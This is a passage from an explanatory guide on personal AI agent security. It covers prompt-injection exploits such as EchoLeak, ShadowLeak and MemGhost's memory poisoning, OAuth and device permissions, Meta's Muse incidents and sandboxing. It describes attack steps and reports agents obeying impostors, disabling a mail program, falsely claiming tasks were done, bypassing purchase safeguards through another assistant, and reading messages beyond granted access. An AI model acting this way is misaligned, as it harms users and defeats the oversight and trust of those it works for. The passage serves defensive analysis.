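Because the rule applies to each session separately, a developer could also split the task between two sessions. One reads the invoice and records the amount and account number, and the other makes the payment but never receives the email. This keeps the request to forward mail away from the session that can act. But the account number still comes from the stranger, so ordinary code would have to compare it with earlier payments. More thorough designs for separating instructions from data are covered in the section on fixed rules on private data.

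A useful assistant can satisfy the rule while its user is available to approve important actions. Meta concedes that background processes are difficult to fit into the rule. An assistant that only flags urgent mail overnight satisfies it, but one that pays bills overnight doesn't, unless some other check is good enough to replace the user. Meta also concedes that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule isn't meant to prevent the assistant's own mistakes either.

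### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how many defences a single email can get past. Copilot is an office assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct how the attack worked.

1. The attacker sent an email worded as a business request to its human reader. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection didn't flag it.
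2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions in it.
3. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. Microsoft's software removed external links written in the usual format but missed an alternative one.
4. The employee's program tried to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocked unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and that service delivered the data to the attacker.

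The employee never had to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection exploit that could steal data from a production system. Whether it was the first depends on which exploits are counted, since Willison lists similar ones against commercial products going back to April 2023. The attack has no known victims, so "real-world" in the title of their paper refers to the product.

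ShadowLeak, a related flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Instructions hidden in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer or company network might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against the public.

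### The attacks of 2026

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that the attacks all expose the same flaw. They do all exploit access that users or developers have granted, but only one, which plants false memories by email, is prompt injection in the strict sense.

Manifold Security's attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it doesn't check that the click is genuine. Another browser extension can forge a click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The user still has to approve the task in the default mode, but it runs silently if "Act without asking" is switched on.

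Manifold had reported the problem in May. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* says that Anthropic restricted which tasks outside software could request, but not which software could request them, and closed the reports as resolved. The Hacker News (2026) examined the current version, confirmed that the weakness remained, and reported no patch as of 14 July.

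Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) describes work by Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showing that fewer than ten malicious examples could make a model write insecure code while otherwise appearing to work. It also reports PromptArmor's finding that connectors often gain new functions through updates the user doesn't control, so a connector approved for reading a calendar may later be able to do more.

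A flaw called ClawJacked let malicious websites take control of OpenClaw assistants running on users' own computers, according to *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, an entry in the OECD's incident database. A news report of 2 March 2026 listed there says that OpenClaw fixed the flaw. The entry's summary also claims that scams followed, but it is weak evidence for this because it is AI-generated and doesn't explain how the takeover worked. Running an assistant at home doesn't isolate it, since the same computer opens web pages written by strangers.

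Browsers also expose signed-in accounts to hostile text. In August the security company Zenity presented more than 20 flaws in AI browsers and extensions from five companies. When the researchers asked Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to sign up for a newsletter, hidden text on the page made it message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this because the agent was using a session the user had already opened. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but Atlas got around them by asking Amazon's own shopping assistant to complete it.

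Zenity also used a calendar invitation to take over a computer through Perplexity's Comet browser, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, Google patched everything Zenity reported in Chrome, while the other companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew of them or didn't think them worth fixing. SC Media considers Chrome the only browser that did well, but the researchers thought Atlas had the strongest protections, according to Gulf News. OpenAI had Zenity's findings in January and says it strengthened Atlas's defences earlier this year.

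### Poisoned memory and malicious skills

An injected instruction to forward mail normally disappears when the session ends, but text saved to long-term memory remains. An attacker could plant a false account number there, and the assistant could use it months later to pay a genuine invoice. This also weakens the Rule of Two, because the assistant may make the payment in a session where it has read no untrusted email.

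Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how well the memory attack, one of the four from July, works when the attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback. They set up a real mail server and counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply, and acted on it in a later session. Their tool, MemGhost, learned to write the emails by practising on the researchers' own copy of an assistant. The researchers then tested it on 56 new cases and compared its emails with simpler, hand-written ones. These are the results when the assistant checked mail in the background.

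| Model | Simplest hand-written email | MemGhost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.6% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5.4% | 75.0% |

A developer who had tested GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6 only with the hand-written emails would have concluded the models were safe. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the simplest email's success rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, while MemGhost's fell by only nine percentage points.

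When a user was present and reading the replies, MemGhost's success fell to 75.0 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 48.2 per cent on Sonnet 4.6. Asking the assistant to list what it had checked and done cut full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 to 1.8 per cent. The question gave the user a good chance of noticing the false memory, but the assistant still saved it in 67.9 per cent of those runs.

According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), the tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show whether such an email would get past a spam filter. The tested models also have successors, which may do better. Web pages can also be used to plant false memories. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes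 a stored "fact" that the assistant uses weeks later in an unrelated task.

Add-on skills can have the same lasting effect. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that a user installs to teach an assistant a new job, such as processing invoices. A malicious skill doesn't need to trick the model into trusting a stranger, because the user installed it and the software presents it as guidance. It can affect every session until someone removes it. The OECD entry reports that malicious skills on ClawHub, where OpenClaw users share skills, stole sensitive information from many users, though it gives no number. Checking a skill at installation may not be enough if its author can change it later, as PromptArmor found with connectors.

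Deleting the original email doesn't remove a poisoned memory or a malicious skill. Repair after a compromise includes finding and undoing their effects.

### Agents of Chaos

Most of these tests cover one kind of attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead had twenty AI researchers interact freely with six OpenClaw assistants for two weeks. Four assistants used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own storage, and had email, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. They could also run any command in a shell, the text interface for controlling a computer. The researchers made ordinary requests, impersonated people and tried to break things.

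Eleven documented cases exposed problems with the assistants. Assistants followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, mistook an impostor for the owner, got stuck in loops that wasted resources, and passed unsafe practices to one another. One assistant had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its entire mail program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, an assistant reported that it had completed a task when the state of the machine showed that it hadn't.

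In some of these failures, the assistant seems to have complied with a request from a person without authority, with no hidden text needed. The plumber's email raised the same problem, because the model has to infer from text who is entitled to give orders. A Discord display name is no better proof of authority than an email signature.

The assistants resisted attacks in five further cases, for example by recognising an injection broadcast to several assistants, refusing to help forge email and rejecting attempts at manipulation.

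The study was exploratory, and a few striking cases aren't enough to estimate a failure rate or compare the two models fairly. The assistants had no restrictions on their tools, which makes destructive commands more likely than in a locked-down product. But OpenClaw on a personal computer can usually reach much more private material than these laboratory machines held. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, so a human usually prompted the assistants to act. The results are therefore weak evidence about assistants that run unattended.

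### How often attacks succeed

In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts hostile text in the data an agent reads and tests whether the agent carries out the attacker's action. It covers harm within a single session. Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark partly because such tests miss false memories that take effect only later.

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 in a simulated world of 30 services and 914 tools. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI model to map how the result of one tool could make another usable, then build scenarios along those paths. In each scenario, the user's request was harmless and the assistant could complete it safely. The team ran 250 scenarios against each model and compared its method with STAC and TRACE, two earlier ways of finding harmful sequences of actions.

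| Model | TRACE | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.0% | 12.4% | 31.6% |

These percentages come from scenarios that could include any of twelve causes of harm, such as prompt injection, misused tools, poisoned memory and faulty planning, so they don't measure prompt injection alone. They also don't estimate how often an assistant causes harm in normal use, because every scenario was an attempt to produce harm.

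The rate depends heavily on the attacker. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced harm in one of 250 scenarios with TRACE and in 19 with X-AgentRed. A model's attack rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker. Opus 4.8 also wrote the X-AgentRed scenarios and simulated the services, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two judges, so the comparison between models may be somewhat skewed. Each test was run only once.

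### Why a low rate doesn't stop a determined attacker

Willison is scornful of filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent raises the number of attempts needed to 693. That is a real improvement, but sending 693 emails costs almost nothing.

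Attempts aren't independent in practice. The same text may fail again for the same reason, so the attacker needs new variants, but he doesn't have to try them on the victim. Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers could refine their text on their own accounts, helped by the detailed replies the assistant gave even when an injection failed. MemGhost was refined entirely in advance and sent each target one email, so a mail provider that blocked senders after ten suspicious messages would not have stopped it.

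Many attackers also don't care whose assistant they fool. An email that fools one assistant in a thousand would compromise about 1,000 of them if a million read it. Successes are likely to cluster, because millions of people use the same few models. A text that reliably fools one copy of a model has a good chance of fooling the others, at least until the vendor changes something.

### The case for training and filters

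Developers still have good reasons to train models against prompt injection and to filter what the models read. Both defenses can act on every message without interrupting the user, and both stop crude attacks that anyone could write. In the MemGhost tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every hand-written email, while the simplest one worked on Grok 4.1 Fast most of the time. Having to train a model instead of typing a sentence probably deters many attackers.

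Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all large language models. It argues for several layers of defence and offers tools that look for injections. Apollo Raines, a developer interviewed by Arntz, thinks every vendor should strip hidden text before it reaches the model, but he expects attackers to keep finding new ways to encode it. He also wants a human to approve payments.

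Two layers of defence can be much better than one if they fail on different messages. If a filter missed 5 per cent of attacks and the model followed 5 per cent of those that reached it, one attack in 400 would succeed. But a skilled attacker looks for text that gets past both. DataSentinel, a filter that Zhang and colleagues tested, missed 91.6 per cent of MemGhost's emails, so it would have added very little protection against them. AgentDoG, which reviews the assistant's actions instead of its mail, missed 93.5 per cent of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4 per cent of those on another assistant.

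Filters also have to let through legitimate emails, such as a plumber's invoice. A good filter would probably catch a request to forward mail that had been added to the invoice, because such a request doesn't belong in a bill. It would have much less evidence of an attack if the only hostile part of the email were the account number.

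## Permissions and credentials

If a forged invoice gets past the filter and the model accepts it, the loss depends on the assistant's permissions, because an assistant that can only read mail can't pay the invoice.

### How OAuth grants access

Most connectors get their access tokens through a standard called OAuth. Connecting a mailbox usually goes like this.

1. The assistant's software sends the user's browser to the mail service, along with a list of the scopes it wants.
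2. The user signs in on the mail service's own page, reads the list and agrees to it.
3. The mail service sends the browser back to the assistant's software with a one-time code.
4. The software contacts the mail service directly and exchanges the code for an access token.

Access tokens are often valid for only about an hour, but the software usually also receives a refresh token, which can last for months. The software can exchange this for new access tokens without asking the user, which is how an assistant can check mail at three in the morning. Access therefore continues until the user revokes it, normally from a list of connected apps in the mail account's security settings. Deleting the assistant's app from a phone doesn't necessarily revoke access.

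Revoking an assistant's access can take a while to work. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so an access token already issued stays valid until it expires. Revocation also doesn't remove mail that the assistant has already copied to its vendor's servers.

Old permissions can carry over to new products. A ChatGPT Dot can use the apps its owner has already connected to ChatGPT, as Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out. Someone who linked a file store last year to ask one question may have given the Dot access to it without realising.

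### What the plumber task needs

Mail scopes generally cover operations, such as reading or sending, and can't be limited to newsletters or to messages from one sender. Services also divide the operations differently. Gmail archives a message by removing its inbox label, and the narrowest scope that allows this also allows sending. Microsoft has separate scopes for changing mail and sending it, so a user who wants an assistant that archives but never sends can enforce that limit through the token. With Gmail, the connector's software has to block sending, which doesn't help if somebody steals the token and uses it elsewhere.

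| Part of the task | Narrowest access that works | Broader access an assistant may have |
|---|---|---|
| Find the newsletters and the invoice | Reading mail | Mail, calendar, contacts and messages |
| Archive the newsletters | Changing mail | Full control of the mailbox, permanent deletion included |
| Read the attached PDF | Nothing beyond reading mail | Every file on the computer |
| Check last year's account number | Reading one account's past payments | Reading every account at the bank |
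| Pay the invoice | One payment of a fixed amount to a named account | A signed-in session at the bank |

Some banking systems already support narrow payment permissions. In Britain's open-banking system, a payment app can send the bank a request for a single payment, specifying the amount and payee, which the customer then approves with the bank. A signed-in browser session doesn't restrict an assistant to one approved payment.

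Vendors understandably want to request more access than a single task needs, because they don't know what the user will ask for tomorrow and each extra consent page interrupts the user. But the assistant keeps that access, and a hostile email that arrives months later could exploit it.

### Operating-system permissions

An assistant that runs on the user's phone or computer may not need OAuth to read private data, because the operating system can let it read what other apps store or display.

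Notification access lets an app see incoming messages and their senders, if the phone shows them in notifications. Accessibility access, which exists for people with disabilities, lets an app read the screen and operate other apps. GSMinfo's *ИИ-агент Meta прочитал переписку в Signal, к которой не имел доступа* calls these two the most dangerous because they apply to every app at once. Screen capture lets an assistant extract text from an image of the screen. On a Mac, Full Disk Access lets software view, change or delete files across the system, and many agents request it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

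In macOS 27.2, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access let an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. The plumber task needs only a small part of that access. A user who grants this access so the assistant can click a button in the mail program also lets it monitor what they type.

### The Reuters investigation of Muse

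Meta employees found that the company's AI assistant, Muse, could read messages in apps they had never connected. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by the assistant for *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (18 November 2026). Many of the posts came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse.

One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. She was sure she hadn't given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

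Other posts described messages that seemed to be meant for someone else. In one employee's regular update on fishing weather and tides, Muse added that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it. Another person had no idea what Muse meant when it offered to message a seller about a coffee table. Staff also received messages about a childcare request, career advice and product orders that had nothing to do with them.

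Some of Muse's errors cost money. One employee reported that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. It also made up prices for products that people then bought. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* says, citing Ars Technica, that Muse signed up a tester's dog for insurance at $888 a month, when the tester had been paying $200.

Reuters then tested how Muse might have reached the Signal message, working with Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device.

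| Device | Result | How Muse reached the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read them | Permission to read push notifications |
| Mac | Muse read them | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | The request was unsuccessful | None |

In both successful tests, Muse used permissions from the initial setup and bypassed Meta's Connector tool, where a user would expect to choose which apps Muse can read. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* notes that Signal's encryption remained intact. Encryption protects a message on its way between devices, but the phone has to decrypt the message to display it. The testers asked Muse for the messages, so their results don't show how often it reads Signal without a request. The evidence that it does so is the employee's account of the reminder.

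Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which Meta had already addressed. According to UA.News, Meta also told Ars Technica that employees have access to different versions of Muse than the public does. The internal posts are therefore weaker evidence about the public product, but the Signal tests involved people from outside the company.

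The statement about explicit permission may be accurate and still not address the employee's complaint. A person can tap "allow" on a request for notification access without realising that this access includes the text of encrypted messages. Reuters concluded that Meta was interpreting users' permissions broadly.

Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to other people or Muse had made them up. The precise figures don't prove the balances were real, because a model can invent a balance to the cent. In the coffee-table case, Muse said it had pulled in some context, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, as was OpenClaw's apology to Yue. Meta says that some of the false reports involved invented Bitcoin balances. In late September, a member of the team behind Muse described a similar user report as a temporary glitch, resolved the same day, but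 the internal posts describe such incidents from mid-September into November. Meta's server records might show where the balances came from. If they came from other people's accounts, the fault would be in the separation between users' accounts, and a more accurate model wouldn't fix it.

An earlier dispute between Inc. columnist Jason Aten and Meta shows how hard it is to find out which permission an assistant used. On 19 September, Meta's assistant Muse suggested an article to Aten based on a private conversation in Apple's Messages app. When he asked where the suggestion came from, Muse replied that it had read notification banners. Aten then checked the Messages database on his Mac and found that Muse's synchronisation had reached row 187,462, and he took this to mean it had covered thousands of items from his history, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*.

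Meta said Muse can read Messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. Aten said that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse didn't appear in the Mac's list for it. David Singleton of Meta conceded that the explanation about banners was wrong. Nobody has published an independent analysis, so the cause could still be a forgotten permission, a confusing interface, a misreading of the database or a bug. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Aten argued that the product shouldn't have left him surprised even if he had clicked on something without realising.

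### How Signal, Apple and Google responded

Signal announced new protections on 20 November, two days after the Reuters article. On iOS 27 the app now blocks screenshots by default. On Android it turns on the existing Screen security setting when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Both measures mainly target the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini.

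Signal's screenshot blocking doesn't stop Muse from reading notifications, which is how it got the messages on Android. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* explains that an agent can also still search files on the device, or read the conversation on the other person's phone if that person has turned the protection off. Users can set Signal to leave the sender and text out of notifications, but they then have to open the app to see who wrote. On the Mac, Signal can't reliably block screenshots. It recommends adding the app to Siri's list of excluded apps, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), but that doesn't restrict Muse.

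Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to provide a documented way for an app to refuse AI access to its screens, files and notifications and still work normally, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, told Reuters that AI companies should honour such refusals and operating systems should enforce them. The request is sensible for a private messenger, but an opt-out available to every app would move the decision from the user to the app's developer. A shop, for example, could use it to block assistants that compare prices. Apple and Google would also have to make sure that the opt-out didn't block screen readers for blind people.

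Apple released its changes on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. Apple split Device Control and Data Access into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for software that controls other apps. Under the second setting, a user can let an assistant work with Mail but not Messages, and can require it to ask each time. An icon in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. Apple kept Full Disk Access but added clearer warnings and a prompt to choose specific folders.

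The update applies only to new requests and leaves existing permissions valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Reuters therefore seems too generous in writing that it "effectively closed" the route Muse had used on the Mac. Someone who gave Muse broad access in September has to remove it in the settings. The update was still in testing, and IBTimes Australia expected a public release in December. Some early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the menu-bar icon. *macOS 27.3* reports that users can turn off the new warnings with typed commands but lose some of the added control if they do.

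Google told Reuters it was considering changes to give people more control over what they authorise. Google and Meta both noted that users must deliberately grant access to Android notifications.

### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Fowler's warning about password resets applies even to an assistant that can only read mail, if it can also operate a web browser. Such an assistant can go to a shop's website, enter the user's email address and click "forgot password". The shop emails a link, the assistant opens it and sets a new password, and the user is locked out. If the shop emails a login code instead, the assistant can read that too.

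In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava says an agent with access to someone's email could reset the passwords for their banking and shopping accounts. Bhargava co-founded Descope, which sells identity security, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. Many banks also require confirmation in their own app or with a card, which makes bank accounts harder to take over this way than shopping accounts, though a shopping account may have a saved payment card.

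The user can reduce this risk by registering important accounts under a second email address that the assistant can't read. This takes an afternoon of changing settings, and a second mailbox is easy to neglect. Passkeys, which let people sign in with a key stored on their device, remove the need for emailed codes, but many sites that accept them still offer a password reset by email. A connector could also hide reset messages from the model, though it would have to recognise them from thousands of services and would miss some.

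### Narrowing the access

The easiest precaution is to start with read-only access. OpenAI does a version of this when its dots do unprompted research in the background. The tools for that research are read-only, so they can't send messages, change content in apps, or control the browser or computer, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Blocking browser control also prevents password resets. The user still has to do the archiving and paying, as in the arrangement Fowler describes. An assistant with any way to send information out could also still disclose what it reads.

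A more thorough option is to give the assistant accounts of its own. It could have an email address to which the user forwards invoices, and a bank account holding £300. A forged invoice could then cost the user at most £300, provided the account has no overdraft. Bhargava similarly recommends that agents have their own identities, which websites can recognise, and only the permissions they need. In a post on securing persistent agents, OpenAI lists "agent identity" among the controls it uses for such agents inside the company.

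The assistant then sees only what the user forwards, though, and the user in our example said the invoice was "somewhere in my email", so the user would have to find it first. A rule that forwards every email containing the word "invoice" would save the search, but it would also forward the forged ones. The assistant would still need access to the main mailbox to archive newsletters. Website operators also have to cooperate, and Bhargava says agents currently use login pages designed for humans, often without the operators knowing.

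Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If a token expires after an hour, the thief has at most an hour, unless the refresh token was stolen too. This helps, but a minute is enough to forward a mailbox's most sensitive messages. Short lifetimes also don't prevent an assistant from misusing a valid token. If the software keeps a refresh token, the user notices no difference, but there is a long-lived credential to steal. Without one, the user has to sign in again every hour and overnight tasks stop.

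A credential broker is useful for sites that have no connector. It stores passwords and fills them in so that the model never receives them. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* describes 1Password's version, which works with Muse, dots and Grok Bot. When the assistant reaches a login page, it identifies itself to 1Password with a special key. 1Password shows the user which agent is requesting access and why. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the username, password and any one-time code through its own secure channel. The approval covers specific items for a single session.

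On 2 December, OpenAI began letting dots sign in to websites with saved logins. Users approve the sign-in, and OpenAI says that with 1Password the model doesn't see the password. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. One approval can therefore give the dot access to an account for weeks on some sites.

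A broker keeps the user's passwords from the model, so an injected instruction can't make the model post them. But the broker doesn't limit what the assistant does after it has signed in. If the assistant signs in to the bank to pay the plumber, it can also pay anybody else the bank allows. Bhargava worries about this combination, in which an agent gets passwords from a vault and then has unrestricted access to the account. Engadget gives a milder example, an assistant that books the wrong holiday with no option to cancel.

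### The token flaw in Muse

An attacker may be able to take control of an assistant even when the model never sees a password. Security researcher Patrick Wardle showed how on 21 September, three days after Meta released Muse's Mac app. Muse sent spoken commands to Meta's servers for transcription, and an undocumented setting in the app determined which server received them. Any program running under the user's account could change that setting without special macOS permissions.

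An attacker could therefore point the app at their own server. When the user next dictated a command, that server would receive the recording and the authentication token that controls Muse. The attacker could then use the token to give Muse commands and use every permission the user had granted it. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

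The attack required malicious software already on the Mac and a user who used voice dictation and had connected apps worth reaching. Singleton emphasised that the attack was local, and Meta removed the setting within a day. But macOS normally restricts what malicious software can reach, and the attack let such software use Muse's access to files, the camera or messages without requesting its own. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* quotes Wardle, via Ars Technica, as saying, "We can just leverage the AI assistant itself." In many of his demonstrations, the user saw no sign that anything was happening.

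Wardle blamed two design errors, according to Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor*. Meta had left its undocumented settings open to change, and it sent speech to the cloud although recent Macs can transcribe it locally. Local transcription would have removed this route of attack, but one token would still control everything the user has connected. A credential broker with a separate approval for each site would have required the user to approve any new sign-in by the attacker, but it would not have protected sites where the assistant was already signed in.

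### People who never consented

A user who connects a mailbox or messaging account agrees on behalf of everyone who has ever written to it. Those people, such as a plumber, a school or a sister on Signal, never see a consent page, and better security on their own devices may not help them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, which discusses a ChatGPT feature that reads iMessages, points out that the privacy of a conversation depends on the person at the other end. It adds that this problem existed before AI and that AI makes it worse.

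Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, helps explain which uses of personal data are objectionable. Under this theory, passing on information is appropriate if it fits the expectations of the setting in which people shared it, so information isn't simply private or public. Those expectations depend on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends and receives it, and the terms on which it is shared.

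A plumber puts an account number on an invoice so that the customer can pay. Sending the number to the bank clearly fits that purpose. Letting an assistant read it to prepare the payment probably does too, although the assistant's vendor is a new recipient. Training a model on it serves a different purpose, which the plumber never agreed to. An OAuth scope can't distinguish between these uses, because it only determines whether the software may read the message containing the invoice.

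The theory is less helpful where people don't yet share expectations. If a friend's assistant summarised a message they had sent, some people would see this as no different from using a spelling checker, while others would feel that the friend had shown the message to a stranger. Both groups can appeal to the ordinary norms of friendship, and people often take years to agree on how such norms apply to a new technology.

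Giving an assistant content for a task doesn't automatically permit the company to use the personal data in it to develop a model, as Gerke explains in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*. From late October 2026, X trained AI models on data that Grok Bot had collected about third parties. This could include pictures and messages that a user gave the assistant to process but that contained information about other people. Dale Sunderland, a commissioner at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, told Politico that the regulator had raised serious concerns and asked X to suspend the practice, and that X had confirmed it had done so.

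The suspension came at the regulator's request, and X had made no public statement about it when Gerke wrote. It covers only training, so Grok Bot can presumably still read a friend's message to answer it. The regulator was also in talks about similar plans with a second technology company, which Sunderland didn't name, so the Irish position may affect more than one assistant.

### Singapore's advice to users

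Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, GovTech and the Infocomm Media Development Authority issued an advisory on personal AI agents on 6 November, naming dots, Hermes, Muse, Grok Bot and OpenClaw as examples. The authorities advise people to connect only the accounts a task needs, start with limited or read-only permissions, and review and revoke permissions regularly, as detailed in CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents*. They also warn against giving an agent passwords or one-time codes, and recommend login methods that require a human to act. The authorities advise users not to share other people's sensitive data unnecessarily, because assistants hold information about the user's contacts.

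The authorities also say to keep agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts. Following this advice would rule out half of the running task, since the assistant could find the plumber's invoice but not pay it. That is very inconvenient, but it is easier to accept because the authorities warn that users may be liable for what their agents do, and Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for Muse's actions.

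Authorities prefer one-time approvals to standing ones. A standing approval exposed the home address of Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, when he asked Muse to help him sell things on Facebook Marketplace. Muse wrote a message template that included the address for pickup. Robb expected it to check with him before sending the message, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and it sent the address to everyone who made an offer. He first thought the assistant had acted without permission, but later explained that he had given it permission by mistake.

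Perhaps the most useful advice is to manage permissions in the app's settings and not rely only on chat instructions, which the agent may not follow consistently. Tom's Guide, by contrast, suggests seven instructions to give a dot, such as to draft emails but never send them without approval. Yue gave OpenClaw a similar instruction. If a user turns off sending in the settings, and the software enforces this outside the model, neither compaction nor a hostile email can remove the restriction.

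However, settings can't express everything a user wants. The same article proposes telling the dot that a budget is a limit on spending and not permission to spend. Few settings pages have a switch for that, and they are unlikely to have one for "leave anything from the school alone". The user still has to put such preferences in words, and should expect the assistant to forget one occasionally. Settings pages usually do have switches for sending, deleting and paying, the actions for which a forgotten instruction does the most harm.

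## Sandboxes for files, programs and network traffic

Switches for sending, deleting and paying control what an assistant does through its connectors, but they don't affect the programs that many assistants can also run. If the plumber's PDF won't open, OpenClaw may install a program that repairs damaged PDFs, and that program can read everything the user's account has access to. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the assistant can reach. The operating system or the hardware enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model behaving well.

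### Five degrees of isolation

Programs normally use the disk and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files and sends data for them. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the enclosed program can still reach.

The simplest sandbox is a restricted process, a command that the assistant's software starts with reduced permissions. Any program the command starts has the same restrictions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses this method on Windows, where it can read the user's files but write only in the current workspace, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*.

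A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, but the program still uses the host's kernel. A WebAssembly runtime executes code in a restricted format, and that code can only use its own memory and call functions the runtime provides. WebAssembly suits a single tool, such as a PDF reader, better than a whole assistant.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down kernel. Amazon runs its customers' code in microVMs using software called Firecracker. Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that a microVM could start in about an eighth of a second and needed less than 5 MB of extra memory. A cloud computer is usually a virtual machine too, but it runs on the vendor's hardware.

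| Method | Shared with the host | What an escape requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel and any files the rules allow | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | Almost no slowdown, but detailed rules to write |
| Container | The kernel and mounted folders | A kernel flaw or excessive privileges | Little slowdown, some setup |
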